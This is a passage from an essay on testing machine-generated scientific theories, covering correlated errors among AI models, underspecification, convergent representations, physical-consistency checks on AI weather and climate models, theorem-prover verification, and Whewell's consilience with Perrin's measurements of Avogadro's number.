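In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

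Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the correct answer, the researchers will record a shared error. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the answers at random for a set of weaker models and found that this hardly affected the correlation. But those models were right only 63% of the time. If a model has an error rate of 8%, mistakes in 3% of the key could account for more than a third of its apparent errors.

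In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events that had already been decided. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 when Spiro left out questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single oracle.

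That conclusion is too strong, because this way of measuring errors produces a high correlation even among forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose two people forecast the probability of heads in coin tosses by picking numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's noise adds 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. Neither has influenced the other, but both forecasts are too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails. Some of the 0.77 must come from chance outcomes like these. Averaging the three models would still gain little accuracy, as Spiro says, but the figure does not show how far they share mistaken beliefs.

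Using many versions of one model adds even less than using several different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label products for online shops, combined 21 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different instructions. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges provided about as much information as 2.6 independent ones.

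### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

All these measurements require known answers, which scientists do not have for a new theory. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much a tester can learn without them. They start with the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

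Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim. If both are 20% and ρ is 0.36, the models will both accept about 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate pair can therefore be a better choice than a more varied one.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to read from the internal representations of 15 open models, drawn from five families, whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

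Their most useful idea for testers is a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester writes pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "5 is less than 8" and "5 is more than 8", and puts each claim to both models separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. Someone testing theories about a new material could do the same with "it conducts better when heated" and "it conducts worse when heated", before anyone has made the material.

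The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors, and the true rate may be much higher. The check can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. On three of the data sets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and contradictions revealed only 2% to 11%. The check works least well on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones people are most likely to trust.

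Gorbett and colleagues also trained a program to detect the models' shared errors from their internal representations. It scored 0.82 on familiar data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 0.65 on new data sets. Testing a theory about something new is more like working with the new data sets.

### From test questions to scientific theories

These results may not apply to science, because agreement on a specific theory rules out chance much better than agreement on a test question does. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so models can easily choose the same one by chance. Two models would hardly ever arrive at the same wrong equation that way, because a scientific theory has an enormous number of possible rivals.

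Agreement among independently trained models may still come from shared sources, which may matter more in science. At the edge of a field, the literature contains the opinions of the people who work in it, and every language model learns from much the same literature. Spiro found a hint of this in forecasting. Across five subject areas, the models' overestimates of the chance of "yes" had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. Five areas are too few to establish that models inherit people's mistakes, but the correlation is what one would expect if they do.

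Models trained on measurements are less influenced by shared opinion, but they are often trained on the same data. The weather models GraphCast and Fuxi come from different developers, but both were trained on past weather. Zhang and colleagues found that both tended to underestimate new records. If both models predicted that a heatwave would be severe but not unprecedented, a forecaster would have had little reason to feel reassured.

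*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately wrote reports on the research questions of 20 published papers. Of the 40 reports, 39 were comparable with the original papers, and none contradicted a paper's main conclusion. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the reports, so it might have missed its own mistakes. Both models could have learned about the papers in training, and not contradicting a conclusion is a lower standard than reaching it independently. The result would be stronger if the researchers had included some papers with conclusions they knew to be false, and both models had contradicted those conclusions.

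### When the data do not settle the theory

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a problem they called underspecification, in which many different models do equally well on the training data and the usual tests. They trained networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting values. The networks did equally well on ordinary test cases but differed when conditions changed. For instance, networks trained to detect eye disease varied in how well they handled images from a type of camera that was not in their training data.

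D'Amour and colleagues also used a simple model of an epidemic to show that the problem is not limited to neural networks. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. If it grows by 10% a day, the rates might be 20% and 10%, or 50% and 40%. Both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, the first pair leads to about 15% of the population being infected at the peak, and the second to about 2%.

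Disagreement among independently trained models is valuable because it shows that the data have not settled the question. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it shows that the data and the models' design together lead to one answer, but not which of them is responsible.

### A thousand networks learn mechanics

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, studied this with a network called MASS, which learns both a quantity that describes a physical system and a rule for getting the motion from it. It works in four steps:

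1. MASS receives the position x and velocity y of a moving object, such as a weight on a spring.
2. A separate part of the network for each system calculates a single number S from x and y.
3. MASS works out how S changes as x and y change, and combines the results into 172 candidate terms.
4. A final layer, which all the systems share, gives each term a weight and adds them up to predict the acceleration.

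The shared layer forces MASS to find one rule for every system. The 172 terms include those needed for the two standard formulations of mechanics, named after William Rowan Hamilton and Joseph-Louis Lagrange. In the systems that Fu and colleagues used first, the Hamiltonian is kinetic energy plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a weight on a spring, in convenient units, they give:

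| | S | Rule for the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian | ½y² + ½x² | −Sₓ | −x |
| Lagrangian | ½y² − ½x² | (Sₓ − Sₓᵧ × y) / Sᵧᵧ | −x |

Here Sₓ is the rate at which S changes with x, and Sₓᵧ and Sᵧᵧ are second derivatives. Both formulations predict the same motion, so no measurement of the spring could distinguish between them.

Fu and colleagues trained MASS from 1,000 random starts, beginning with a spring and then adding a pendulum, gravity, a spring obeying special relativity and two invented systems. They classified each network by whether kinetic and potential energy had the same sign in its S, as in a Hamiltonian, or opposite signs, as in a Lagrangian.

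On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned something like a Hamiltonian. As the networks were trained on harder systems, they shifted to something like a Lagrangian and relied on fewer terms. In one network, the number of important terms for the spring fell from 20 to 6 by the time it had learned four systems.

Which networks succeeded depended heavily on their random start. One did well until the pendulum was introduced, another until gravity, and a third until the relativistic spring. The share of networks that were accurate at every stage fell with each new system, although some that failed early recovered later. Evidently, some of the networks that agreed on the spring had not learned rules that would work for other systems.

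Fu and colleagues answer the question in their title with a qualified yes, partly because the main patterns of activity in networks trained on the same system are strongly correlated. But they note that in the simpler systems this main pattern mostly corresponds to the true acceleration. Any two networks that predict the acceleration correctly would agree on it, whatever theory they used.

The networks shifted from the Hamiltonian and converged on the Lagrangian partly because of the coordinates that Fu and colleagues chose for all of them, which makes the shift less surprising. The researchers acknowledge that the Hamiltonian form could not predict the harder systems accurately in those coordinates. It could have done so in others.

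The early agreement is more instructive for a tester. More than 90% of the networks favoured the Hamiltonian form for a pendulum, although the Lagrangian form describes a pendulum equally well. Since the data did not favour either form, the preference must have come from the networks' design or training procedure. Someone who assumed the networks were independent would have mistaken their agreement for overwhelming evidence about pendulums.

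All 1,000 networks also chose from the same 172 terms, so none could have found a law that needed any other term. Fu and colleagues suggest that their results rule out a third description of mechanics within that set of terms. Their first experiments with network size suggested that larger networks agree more. Networks with a different architecture were too unstable to train well, so it remains unclear whether networks of a different design would have reached the same theory.

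### Fifty-nine models of matter

In a larger study, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The models have very different designs and training data. Some take the position of every atom as input, others take a molecule's formula as a string of letters, and a few are general language models.

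The researchers gave the models the same structures and compared their internal representations. The numbers in two networks are not directly comparable, so the researchers compared patterns in them. A local measure tested whether two models place the same structures close together, for instance whether both represent ethanol as very similar to methanol and quite unlike benzene. Global measures compared the arrangement of all the structures at once and assessed how much information one model's representation contains about another's.

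On inorganic materials of the kind many of the models had trained on, models that predicted a material's energy more accurately had representations closer to that of the most accurate model. The weak models' representations differed from those of the good models and from each other. Even models given molecules as strings of letters had representations that partly matched those of models given atomic positions. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality.

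Shared training data could also explain some of the convergence. On familiar materials, models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did. Most of the materials models were also trained on energies calculated with PBE, an approximation to quantum mechanics, rather than measured in a laboratory. If PBE is wrong about a certain kind of material, models that reproduce it accurately will converge on the same error. An experimental test would compare the models' predictions with measurements on materials for which PBE is known to fail.

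When the researchers gave the models structures unlike those in most of their training data, such as large organic molecules, nearly all the models predicted energies badly. Yet by the global measures, their representations became more alike, because nearly all of them left out much of the information needed to tell the molecules apart. The similarity between models now depended on their architecture instead of their training data. A tester who looked only at global agreement would have become more confident in the models on structures where their predictions were poor.

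The local measure, by contrast, showed less agreement on the unfamiliar molecules. Two poor representations can place molecules in roughly the same overall arrangement and still disagree about which ones are neighbours. Testers who compare representations should therefore use both kinds of measure. They should also include an untrained network of the same design, because if it agrees with the others too, the agreement does not come from what they learned.

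A model that doesn't match the others has not necessarily failed, since a model with a better theory than all the others would also fail to match them. MACE-OFF was very accurate on a standard set of small molecules, but its representation did not match those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it works only for a narrow range of molecules. The evidence for this came from a broader test, on which a rival did much better, rather than from the mismatch.

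### Making models more independent

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models have less in common. Training from new random starts is the easiest way to vary them but helps the least, because all the networks keep the same data and design. Varying the architecture matters most outside the training range, where Edamadaka and colleagues found that architecture shapes what models have in common. Within the training range, varying the data matters more.

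Models trained on separate parts of one data set can still make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained each of two classifiers on a separate half of the data. For one type of classifier, the correlation of errors fell by only 0.04 and the share of false claims that both accepted did not change, while the better classifier's error rate rose from 18.6% to 21%. If an instrument is faulty, its errors can affect both halves of the data. Data from different instruments, laboratories or methods would remove more of the shared error.

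Adding weaker models can also help. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models had an effective number of 1.9, which rose to 3.8 when they added five small open models that made different mistakes. But the group of 11 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while three of the leading models by themselves were right 93.3% of the time. The weaker models are more useful for flagging results that need a closer look than for voting. If they disagree with the leading models, a tester can use the disagreement to choose a crucial experiment.

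Astronomers took more thorough precautions before they published the first image of a black hole in 2019. Data from the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes, are consistent with more than one image, so software has to fill in what is missing. Four teams made images without seeing each other's work, using different kinds of software, and all four found a ring. A fault in the data could still have misled all four, because they used the same data. To check whether the software tended to produce rings, the astronomers also ran it on simulated data from objects of other shapes, including a disc without a hole.

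That last check estimates c directly, so it can be adapted to machine-generated theories. A tester could create artificial data sets in which the theory is false but everything else is as similar as possible, train the models on each, and count how often they all arrive at the theory anyway. If they never did so in 60 trials, c would probably be below 5%, because a c of 5% would give only a 4.6% chance of that result (0.95⁶⁰). For models that are too expensive to retrain, the tester could instead change the evidence they receive, as Zhang and Li did when they reversed results in biological data.

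Trials of this kind detect only the shared causes that the artificial data reproduce. If every real measurement came from a badly calibrated instrument and the tester did not know about the fault, the simulated measurements would not include it. The models could then pass all 60 trials and still agree on a false theory when given the real data.

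## Consistency with established results

Several models can share a mistake that nobody knows about, so testers also compare a machine-generated theory with what scientists have already established. This check takes little work because the older results already exist. But a theory may be consistent with those results in one sense and not in another.

### Three demands

A tester might demand that a theory:

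1. reproduce known measurements, such as the observed positions of Mars;
2. respect known constraints, such as conservation laws (the total energy of an isolated system stays the same) and symmetries (an experiment gives the same result if someone turns the whole apparatus to face another way);
3. reduce to the older theory wherever the older theory works, meaning that the two give practically the same predictions there.

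Einstein's special theory of relativity is the standard example of the third. In Newtonian mechanics, moving clocks keep the same time as stationary ones. In relativity, a clock moving at speed v runs slow by the fraction

1 − √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light.

| Speed of the clock | Time it loses |
|---|---|
| 250 metres per second (an airliner) | 1 second in about 90,000 years |
| 10% of the speed of light | 0.5% |
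| 50% of the speed of light | 13% |
| 90% of the speed of light | 56% |

At everyday speeds, the predictions of Newtonian mechanics and special relativity differ too little for anyone to notice. Newtonian mechanics could therefore pass many tests even though it is wrong that clocks run at the same rate however fast they move.

The third demand covers more cases than the first, because an older theory also makes predictions about things nobody has measured. If physicists trust Newtonian mechanics for slow objects in general, they can compare a new theory with it for any slow object, measured or not.

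### What a tester can check from outputs

Testers can check the first demand without understanding the theory, by running it on old cases and comparing its outputs with the measurements. They can usually check the second in the same way. For a conservation law, they add up the conserved quantity at each moment of a forecast. For rotational symmetry, they rotate the input and see whether the output rotates with it. For the third, they run the old and new theories on the same cases, but they have to know where the old theory works. Comparing outputs can establish agreement only in the cases tested. If the new theory is a readable equation, a mathematician can often prove that it agrees with the old one throughout a region.

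Checks against established results are better at eliminating theories than at confirming them. Suppose a true theory would pass a test of energy conservation 99% of the time, and a false theory trained on good data would pass 80% of the time. A pass is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the theory is true, but a failure is 20 times as likely if it is false.

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, applied checks of this kind to ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. For example, they calculated the total mass of dry air by dividing the surface pressure by the strength of gravity, subtracting the water vapour and summing over the globe. This total should stay constant. The mass of water in the air can change as water enters and leaves, so they compared its trend with that in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most AI weather models are trained.

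| Model | Drift in dry air per day | Drift in water vapour per day, relative to ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather (network) | +0.0023% | −0.27% |
| GraphCast (network) | −0.0031% | +0.18% |
| NeuralGCM (network plus physics equations) | −0.0001% | +0.02% |
| Leading European physics-based model | +0.0003% | −0.10% |

After ten days, Pangu-Weather's atmosphere is nearly 3% too dry, but a small violation of conservation is not enough to reject a model. The physics-based model also loses water, and ERA5's own budget does not balance perfectly. NeuralGCM's figure for dry air is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers took the model's surface pressure from ERA5.

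The test also depends on which outputs a model provides. Kasteleyn and colleagues had to leave another model, FuXi, out of these calculations because its published forecasts did not include humidity.

A model can satisfy an approximate law too closely. The pressure difference between two heights nearly balances the weight of the air between them. By the tenth day, the AI models were closer to perfect balance than ERA5 was, probably because they smooth out the small-scale variation of real weather.

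### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find out whether an AI weather model had learned physics. It tested Pangu-Weather on four artificial situations whose outcomes meteorologists already knew from theory, observation and simulation.

They started with the average weather for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Left alone, the model would change this average, so they subtracted that change at every step:

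next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + any added heating

Here N is Pangu-Weather. If the current state is the average and nothing is added, the next state is also the average, so any change after a disturbance must be the model's response to it.

The experiments were:

- **Heating the tropics.** They warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day. Winds converged along the equator, a pair of rotating flows formed on either side of it, and waves spread towards both poles over 20 days. Theorists had described this pattern decades earlier.
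- **Disturbing the winter jet stream.** A small trough over the western Pacific grew into a chain of storms with realistic fronts. In summer conditions the storms were much weaker, as they should be.
- **Lowering the pressure without adding wind.** Air first rushed towards the low, then turned as the Earth's rotation deflected it. After six hours it was circling the low, which is about the right speed of adjustment.
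- **Starting a hurricane.** Weak low-pressure systems in the Atlantic died out, while those more than about 5 hectopascals deep grew rapidly. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, even a strong one decayed.

Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training forces it to spread at a realistic speed. It did not, and they concluded that the model "encodes realistic physics".

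The third experiment is the most convincing because a deep low with no wind around it hardly ever occurs outside the tropics, so the model could not have copied the answer from a similar day. The hurricane experiment is weaker evidence, since Pangu-Weather had trained on decades of real hurricanes, and FourCastNet failed on strong storms when its training data contained none. The researchers also chose the experiments subjectively, judged most results by their general pattern, and did not run a physics-based model for comparison.

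Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, trained separately to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. The experiments showed abrupt jumps where one network took over from another. If all four had learned exactly the same laws, their forecasts should have joined smoothly.

A different network, SFNO, has since passed a similar test. According to *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (2024), it remained stable and behaved broadly as expected when researchers gave it an idealised developing storm.

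### Dynamical fidelity

A forecast that tomorrow's weather will be identical to today's conserves mass, water and energy perfectly, but it is useless. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point. Each constraint rules out some of the ways a system could change over time, but a model can satisfy every constraint testers can check and still change in the wrong way, unless those constraints leave only one possibility. The paper uses the term "dynamical fidelity" for the further property of following the system's real evolution.

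To measure part of a model's consistency with established results, researchers studied an index of the air circulation around the Arctic. They took 772 winter dates when the index was close to zero and searched ERA5 weather data for earlier conditions, such as unusually strong atmospheric waves in a certain region, that predicted how the index would change over the next ten days. They kept the 672 relationships that held up across different winters, fixed the list, and then checked whether three AI models reproduced them.

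| Model | Average temperature error, days 6–10 | Average error in the relationships, days 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 1.76 °C | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 2.17 °C | 0.09 |
| GraphCast | 2.29 °C | 0.17 |

The last column is in standard deviations of the index. FengWu forecast temperature and wind most accurately at every stage, and it reproduced the relationships best for the first three days. By the tenth day it reproduced them worst of the three models, which its forecast errors alone would not have shown.

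These relationships are correlations rather than known mechanisms. Some also depend on weather from well before the forecast begins, which the models do not receive directly, so a model may miss these relationships because it lacks that information. Even so, the 2026 results make the 2023 conclusion look too simple. Pangu-Weather preserves the relationships better than its rivals but loses water faster than the physics-based model, so it has learned some parts of atmospheric physics better than others.

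### Agreement that comes from fitting

A model trained on established results may agree with them only because training fitted it to them. This is the old problem of accommodation, and it makes agreement with established results an especially weak test for neural networks.

Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, tested AI climate models trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The models were given historical sea temperatures and sea ice and had to produce the corresponding atmosphere. High above the equator, the winds switch between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months. For one model, cBottle-1-3, the correlation with these winds was 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024, after the training period.

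The perfect match was suspicious even before the later data exposed it. The switching arises within the atmosphere and does not follow from sea temperatures, so a model that had learned only the physics should not have reproduced the timing of each switch. It had probably learned to identify the dates.

Another model, ACE2-ERA5, also received the level of carbon dioxide. It reproduced the warming of the land well, but when the researchers held carbon dioxide constant and still let the sea temperatures rise, the land no longer warmed. In physics-based models, warmer seas alone produce about two-thirds of the land warming. ACE2-ERA5 had apparently relied on the carbon dioxide level to predict the warming, without learning the effect of the warmer seas.

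Testers can find both kinds of false agreement without inspecting the network's internals. They can compare its performance inside and outside the training period, or change one input at a time and check whether the output changes as accepted theory predicts.

However, fitting a model to data does not guarantee that it will agree with that data. All the AI models underestimated a well-documented change in summer winds over Europe, even though their training data included the change. Reproducing known results is therefore still a useful minimum requirement.

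### Deriving an equation from accepted axioms

When a theory is a readable equation, software can check whether it follows from accepted axioms. In *AI Descartes*, Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021) combined symbolic regression with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The theorem prover tries to derive each equation that fits the data, or to show that it contradicts the axioms. If an equation is not derivable, the system estimates how far its predictions are from those of a derivable equation.

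They tried it on Kepler's third law, which relates the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other to their masses and the distance d between them. The derivation goes like this:

1. Gravity supplies the force that keeps the second body in orbit: Gm₁m₂/d² = m₂d₂w², where w is the rate of rotation and d₂ is the distance from the second body to the centre of mass.
2. The centre of mass divides the distance so that d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂).
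3. Therefore w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³.
4. Since p = 2π/w, it follows that p = √(4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂))).

For pairs of stars, choosing an equation by fit alone would have given the wrong one. The best-fitting equation was a long expression with a largest error of 0.15%. A much simpler one, √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) in rescaled units, had a largest error of 0.53%, but it is almost exactly Kepler's law and stayed within about 0.2% of the derivable formula throughout the range of the data.

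The method is slow. In a test on how gases stick to surfaces, the theorem prover ran out of time on nine of 14 equations, including two that had the accepted form. The method also requires someone to write the axioms in a form a computer can use.

A later system, AI-Hilbert, uses the axioms while it searches for an equation. As described by Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, it looks for the equation with the lowest value of

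misfit to the data + λ × distance from the accepted theory

where the user chooses λ, the weight given to theory. It handles only laws that people can write with polynomials, but it returns a certificate that anyone can check. To see what a certificate looks like, take two axioms of Newtonian mechanics, that momentum is p = mv and that kinetic energy is E = ½mv². Does 2mE = p² follow? The certificate is

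2mE − p² = m(2E − mv²) − (p + mv)(p − mv)

Multiplying out the brackets confirms that both sides are equal. Under the axioms, 2E − mv² and p − mv are both zero, so the right-hand side is zero and 2mE must equal p². This can be checked without knowing how the software found it.

### Why nature has no proof checker

Mathematicians have a more general tool in proof checkers such as Lean. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows. The proof can then be certain even if few people understand it.

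In their review of verification, Cornelio and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on about a million problems translated into Lean and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People still have to check that the formal statement of a theorem means what they intended, but they do not have to follow the proof.

A checked proof about a physical equation doesn't show that the equation describes nature. For example, the derivation of 2mE = p² is valid, but the formula is wrong for particles moving close to the speed of light, a limit that only observation can reveal.

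A certificate shows that a law follows from its axioms, but in science the axioms are empirical claims that could be false. Scientists also have no single agreed set of axioms. Cornelio and colleagues point out in the same review that quantum mechanics and the accepted theory of gravity are inconsistent. Fields outside physics often have few exact laws to use as axioms. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, concludes that no single framework can verify every scientific claim, because biologists may need laboratory tests and doctors may need clinical trials.

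### Theories that overturn accepted results

The main objection to checking consistency is that it penalises theories that are right to contradict what scientists believe. An example from the AI Descartes experiments is a clock in which a flash of light travels straight up from one mirror to another a distance L away, while the clock moves sideways at speed v. A stationary observer sees the light follow a longer, slanted path. If the light takes time t, its path has length √(L² + v²t²).

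Suppose light always travels at speed c. Then ct = √(L² + v²t²), which gives

t = (L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

so the moving clock runs slow. Now suppose that light picks up the clock's sideways motion, as a ball thrown from a train would. Its speed is √(c² + v²), the extra speed exactly makes up for the extra distance, and t = L/c. The clock keeps normal time.

Cornelio and colleagues used symbolic regression to find four formulas that fitted measurements from very precise atomic clocks. When they gave the theorem prover a Newtonian assumption about light, all four formulas failed. A physicist in 1900 who trusted such a program would have thrown out formulas that were nearly right. But if the measurements are reliable, the formulas' failure is also evidence against the Newtonian assumption.

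The usual reply is that a new theory has to agree with an old theory's successful predictions but not with its assumptions. Relativity contradicts Newton's assumptions about time, but it gives the same results for slow objects. In chemistry, Johannes van der Waals replaced the ideal gas law, PV = RT for one unit of gas, with

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where a and b are constants for each gas. When the gas is spread thinly, V is very large, a/V² and b hardly matter, and the old law returns. Testers who use limiting cases in this way would have accepted both new theories.

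This is a good reply, but it assumes that scientists know where the old theory works, and sometimes they do not. Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, mention that the most widely accepted models of the Big Bang predict about three times as much lithium as astronomers observe. Nobody knows yet whether the models or something else is at fault, so a theory that predicted less lithium should not lose credit for disagreeing with them. Established measurements may be wrong too. ERA5 shows the air low over the tropics drying in the 1980s, which neither the physics-based nor the AI models reproduce. Baxter and colleagues note that the drying may be an error in ERA5, and other reconstructions disagree about it.

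Passing the test is also weak evidence for a new theory, because anyone can add a term to Newton's laws that is negligible at low speeds and wrong at high ones. As with the two pendulum formulas, testers need results from conditions where the theories' predictions differ.

Software can make a failure more informative. AI Noether starts with an equation that does not follow from the axioms and looks for a missing axiom that would make it follow. Suppose the only axiom is E = ½mv², and the data suggest that 2mE = p². Combining the two gives m²v² = p², or

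(p − mv)(p + mv) = 0

One of the brackets must be zero, so the missing axiom is either p = mv or p = −mv. The software returns both candidates, and a physicist would choose the first because momentum points in the direction of motion. A scientist can therefore judge whether the missing assumption is believable instead of rejecting the equation. In tests, Srivastava and colleagues recovered axioms that they had removed from the derivation of Kepler's law. Like AI-Hilbert, the method works only with polynomials, and it cannot be used on a network until someone extracts an equation from the network.

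### How scientists judge plausibility

Most hypotheses stated in words can't be checked against axioms, so scientists have to judge whether they fit what they know. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on these judgements from a survey of researchers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers rated hypotheses that language models had generated from the questions in their own recent papers. Of the 6,749 participants, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

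The scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them. When deciding what to pursue, they weighted probability about two and a half times as heavily as novelty (0.31 against 0.12). Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the machine's hypotheses even though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

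Some of this preference is reasonable. A scientist with limited time should usually prefer an idea that is likely to work, and hypotheses similar to an expert's own may be more likely to be true. The survey cannot show how much of the preference is bias, because nobody tested the hypotheses. But if reviewers favour familiar ideas, a theory that contradicts their expectations will be less likely to be tested than its merits justify.

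Language models are not yet a good substitute for scientists in judging hypotheses. The models that Bao and colleagues tested gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly high score, and their ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 at most. A better safeguard is to ask reviewers which established result a hypothesis contradicts, and under what conditions scientists have tested that result. If reviewers cannot name a contradicted result, the hypothesis may only be unfamiliar.

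## Consilience across different classes of facts

Consilience is a harder test of a theory than agreement with the established results in its field, because a theory can agree with all of those results and still be only a good summary of them. Whewell defined consilience in *Novum organon renovatum* (1858) as the agreement of two inductions drawn from different classes of facts. He used "induction" to mean a general claim that connects a set of facts through an idea that the facts alone do not supply, as Kepler connected the observed positions of Mars through the idea of an ellipse.

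Whewell's main example of consilience was Newton's theory of gravitation. From Kepler's law relating the planets' distances to their periods, Newton inferred that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. The same rule also explains why orbits are ellipses and, if all bodies attract one another, why the Moon and planets show small irregularities in their motions. Newton then used the theory, without adding a new kind of force, to explain something that seemed unrelated to orbits. The Earth's axis slowly changes direction, turning full circle in about 26,000 years, because the Sun and Moon pull on the bulge around the equator.

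Whewell thought false theories need a new part for each new class of facts. The theory that light consists of particles explained reflection and refraction. Its supporters gave the particles alternating "fits" to explain the colours of thin films, and "sides" to explain polarisation. The wave theory needed far fewer additions. The wavelength Thomas Young calculated from the fringes of shadows also nearly matched the one he had calculated from thin films.

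Whewell claimed that no false hypothesis had ever achieved consilience. His two best examples now count against this claim. The wave theory of his day assumed that light travels through an ether, which physicists later abandoned, and Newton's theory gives the wrong orbit for Mercury. But physicists still use Newton's inverse-square law as an approximation, and they still describe light with wave equations. Consilience is therefore strong evidence that a theory is at least partly true, but not that all of it is.

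A theory shows consilience when it was devised to explain one class of facts and turns out to explain another. Consistency with other theories is not enough. A theory of heredity is consistent with Newton's law of gravity only because it has no bearing on gravity, and a theory that reduces to an older one may explain nothing further. Consilience also differs from agreement among models, in which several models give the same answer about one class of facts. Many scientists now use the word more loosely, for any claim that separate lines of evidence support. Such support can be good evidence too, but it doesn't require the claim to explain facts beyond those it was devised for.

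### Perrin and the number of molecules

In 1900 some leading scientists still doubted that molecules exist. The French physicist Jean Perrin answered them by working out Avogadro's number, N, in many unrelated ways. N is the number of molecules in one mole of a substance. A mole of helium weighs about 4 grams.

One method used tiny grains of resin in water. Gravity pulls the grains down, but collisions with water molecules keep scattering them upwards, so they thin out with height as the atmosphere does. If their number halves over a height h, then

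N = RT ln 2 / (mgh)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, g the acceleration due to gravity, and m the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces. In one experiment m was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and h was about 30 micrometres, which gives N ≈ 7 × 10²³.

Another method measured how far single grains wander in a given time. A third had nothing to do with grains. Radium emits alpha particles, each of which becomes a helium atom, so physicists could count the particles, measure the helium and divide one by the other. Perrin's 1913 book *Les Atomes* lists about a dozen results, including these:

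| Evidence | N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Thinning of grains with height | 6.8 |
| Wandering of grains | 6.9 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Light from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Helium from radium | 6.4 |

The modern value is 6.02, and every result on Perrin's list lay between 6.0 and 7.5.

If molecules did not exist, we would have no reason to expect these formulas to give the same number. Suppose each formula could then give any value from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶, with each power of ten equally likely. The chance of one formula landing within 25% of a given value would be about 4%, and the chance of three more all doing so would be about 1 in 20,000. A shared mistake could make agreement much more likely, as it can with models trained on the same data. Evidence from different classes of facts is valuable largely because it is open to different errors. An error in the size of the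 grains, for example, would not affect the helium result.

Perrin's calculations assume the molecular theory, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen has objected that they therefore cannot prove it. But this assumption did not guarantee that their answers would agree. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the best-known doubters, had accepted atoms by 1909, partly because of Perrin's experiments.

### Forster's account and Mill's doubts

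The philosopher Malcolm Forster made Whewell's idea more precise. On his account, a theory achieves consilience when it contains a quantity that independent sets of data can each measure, and the measurements agree. In Newton's theory, one such quantity is GM, the gravitational constant times the mass of the Earth. A falling apple gives one value and the Moon's orbit another:

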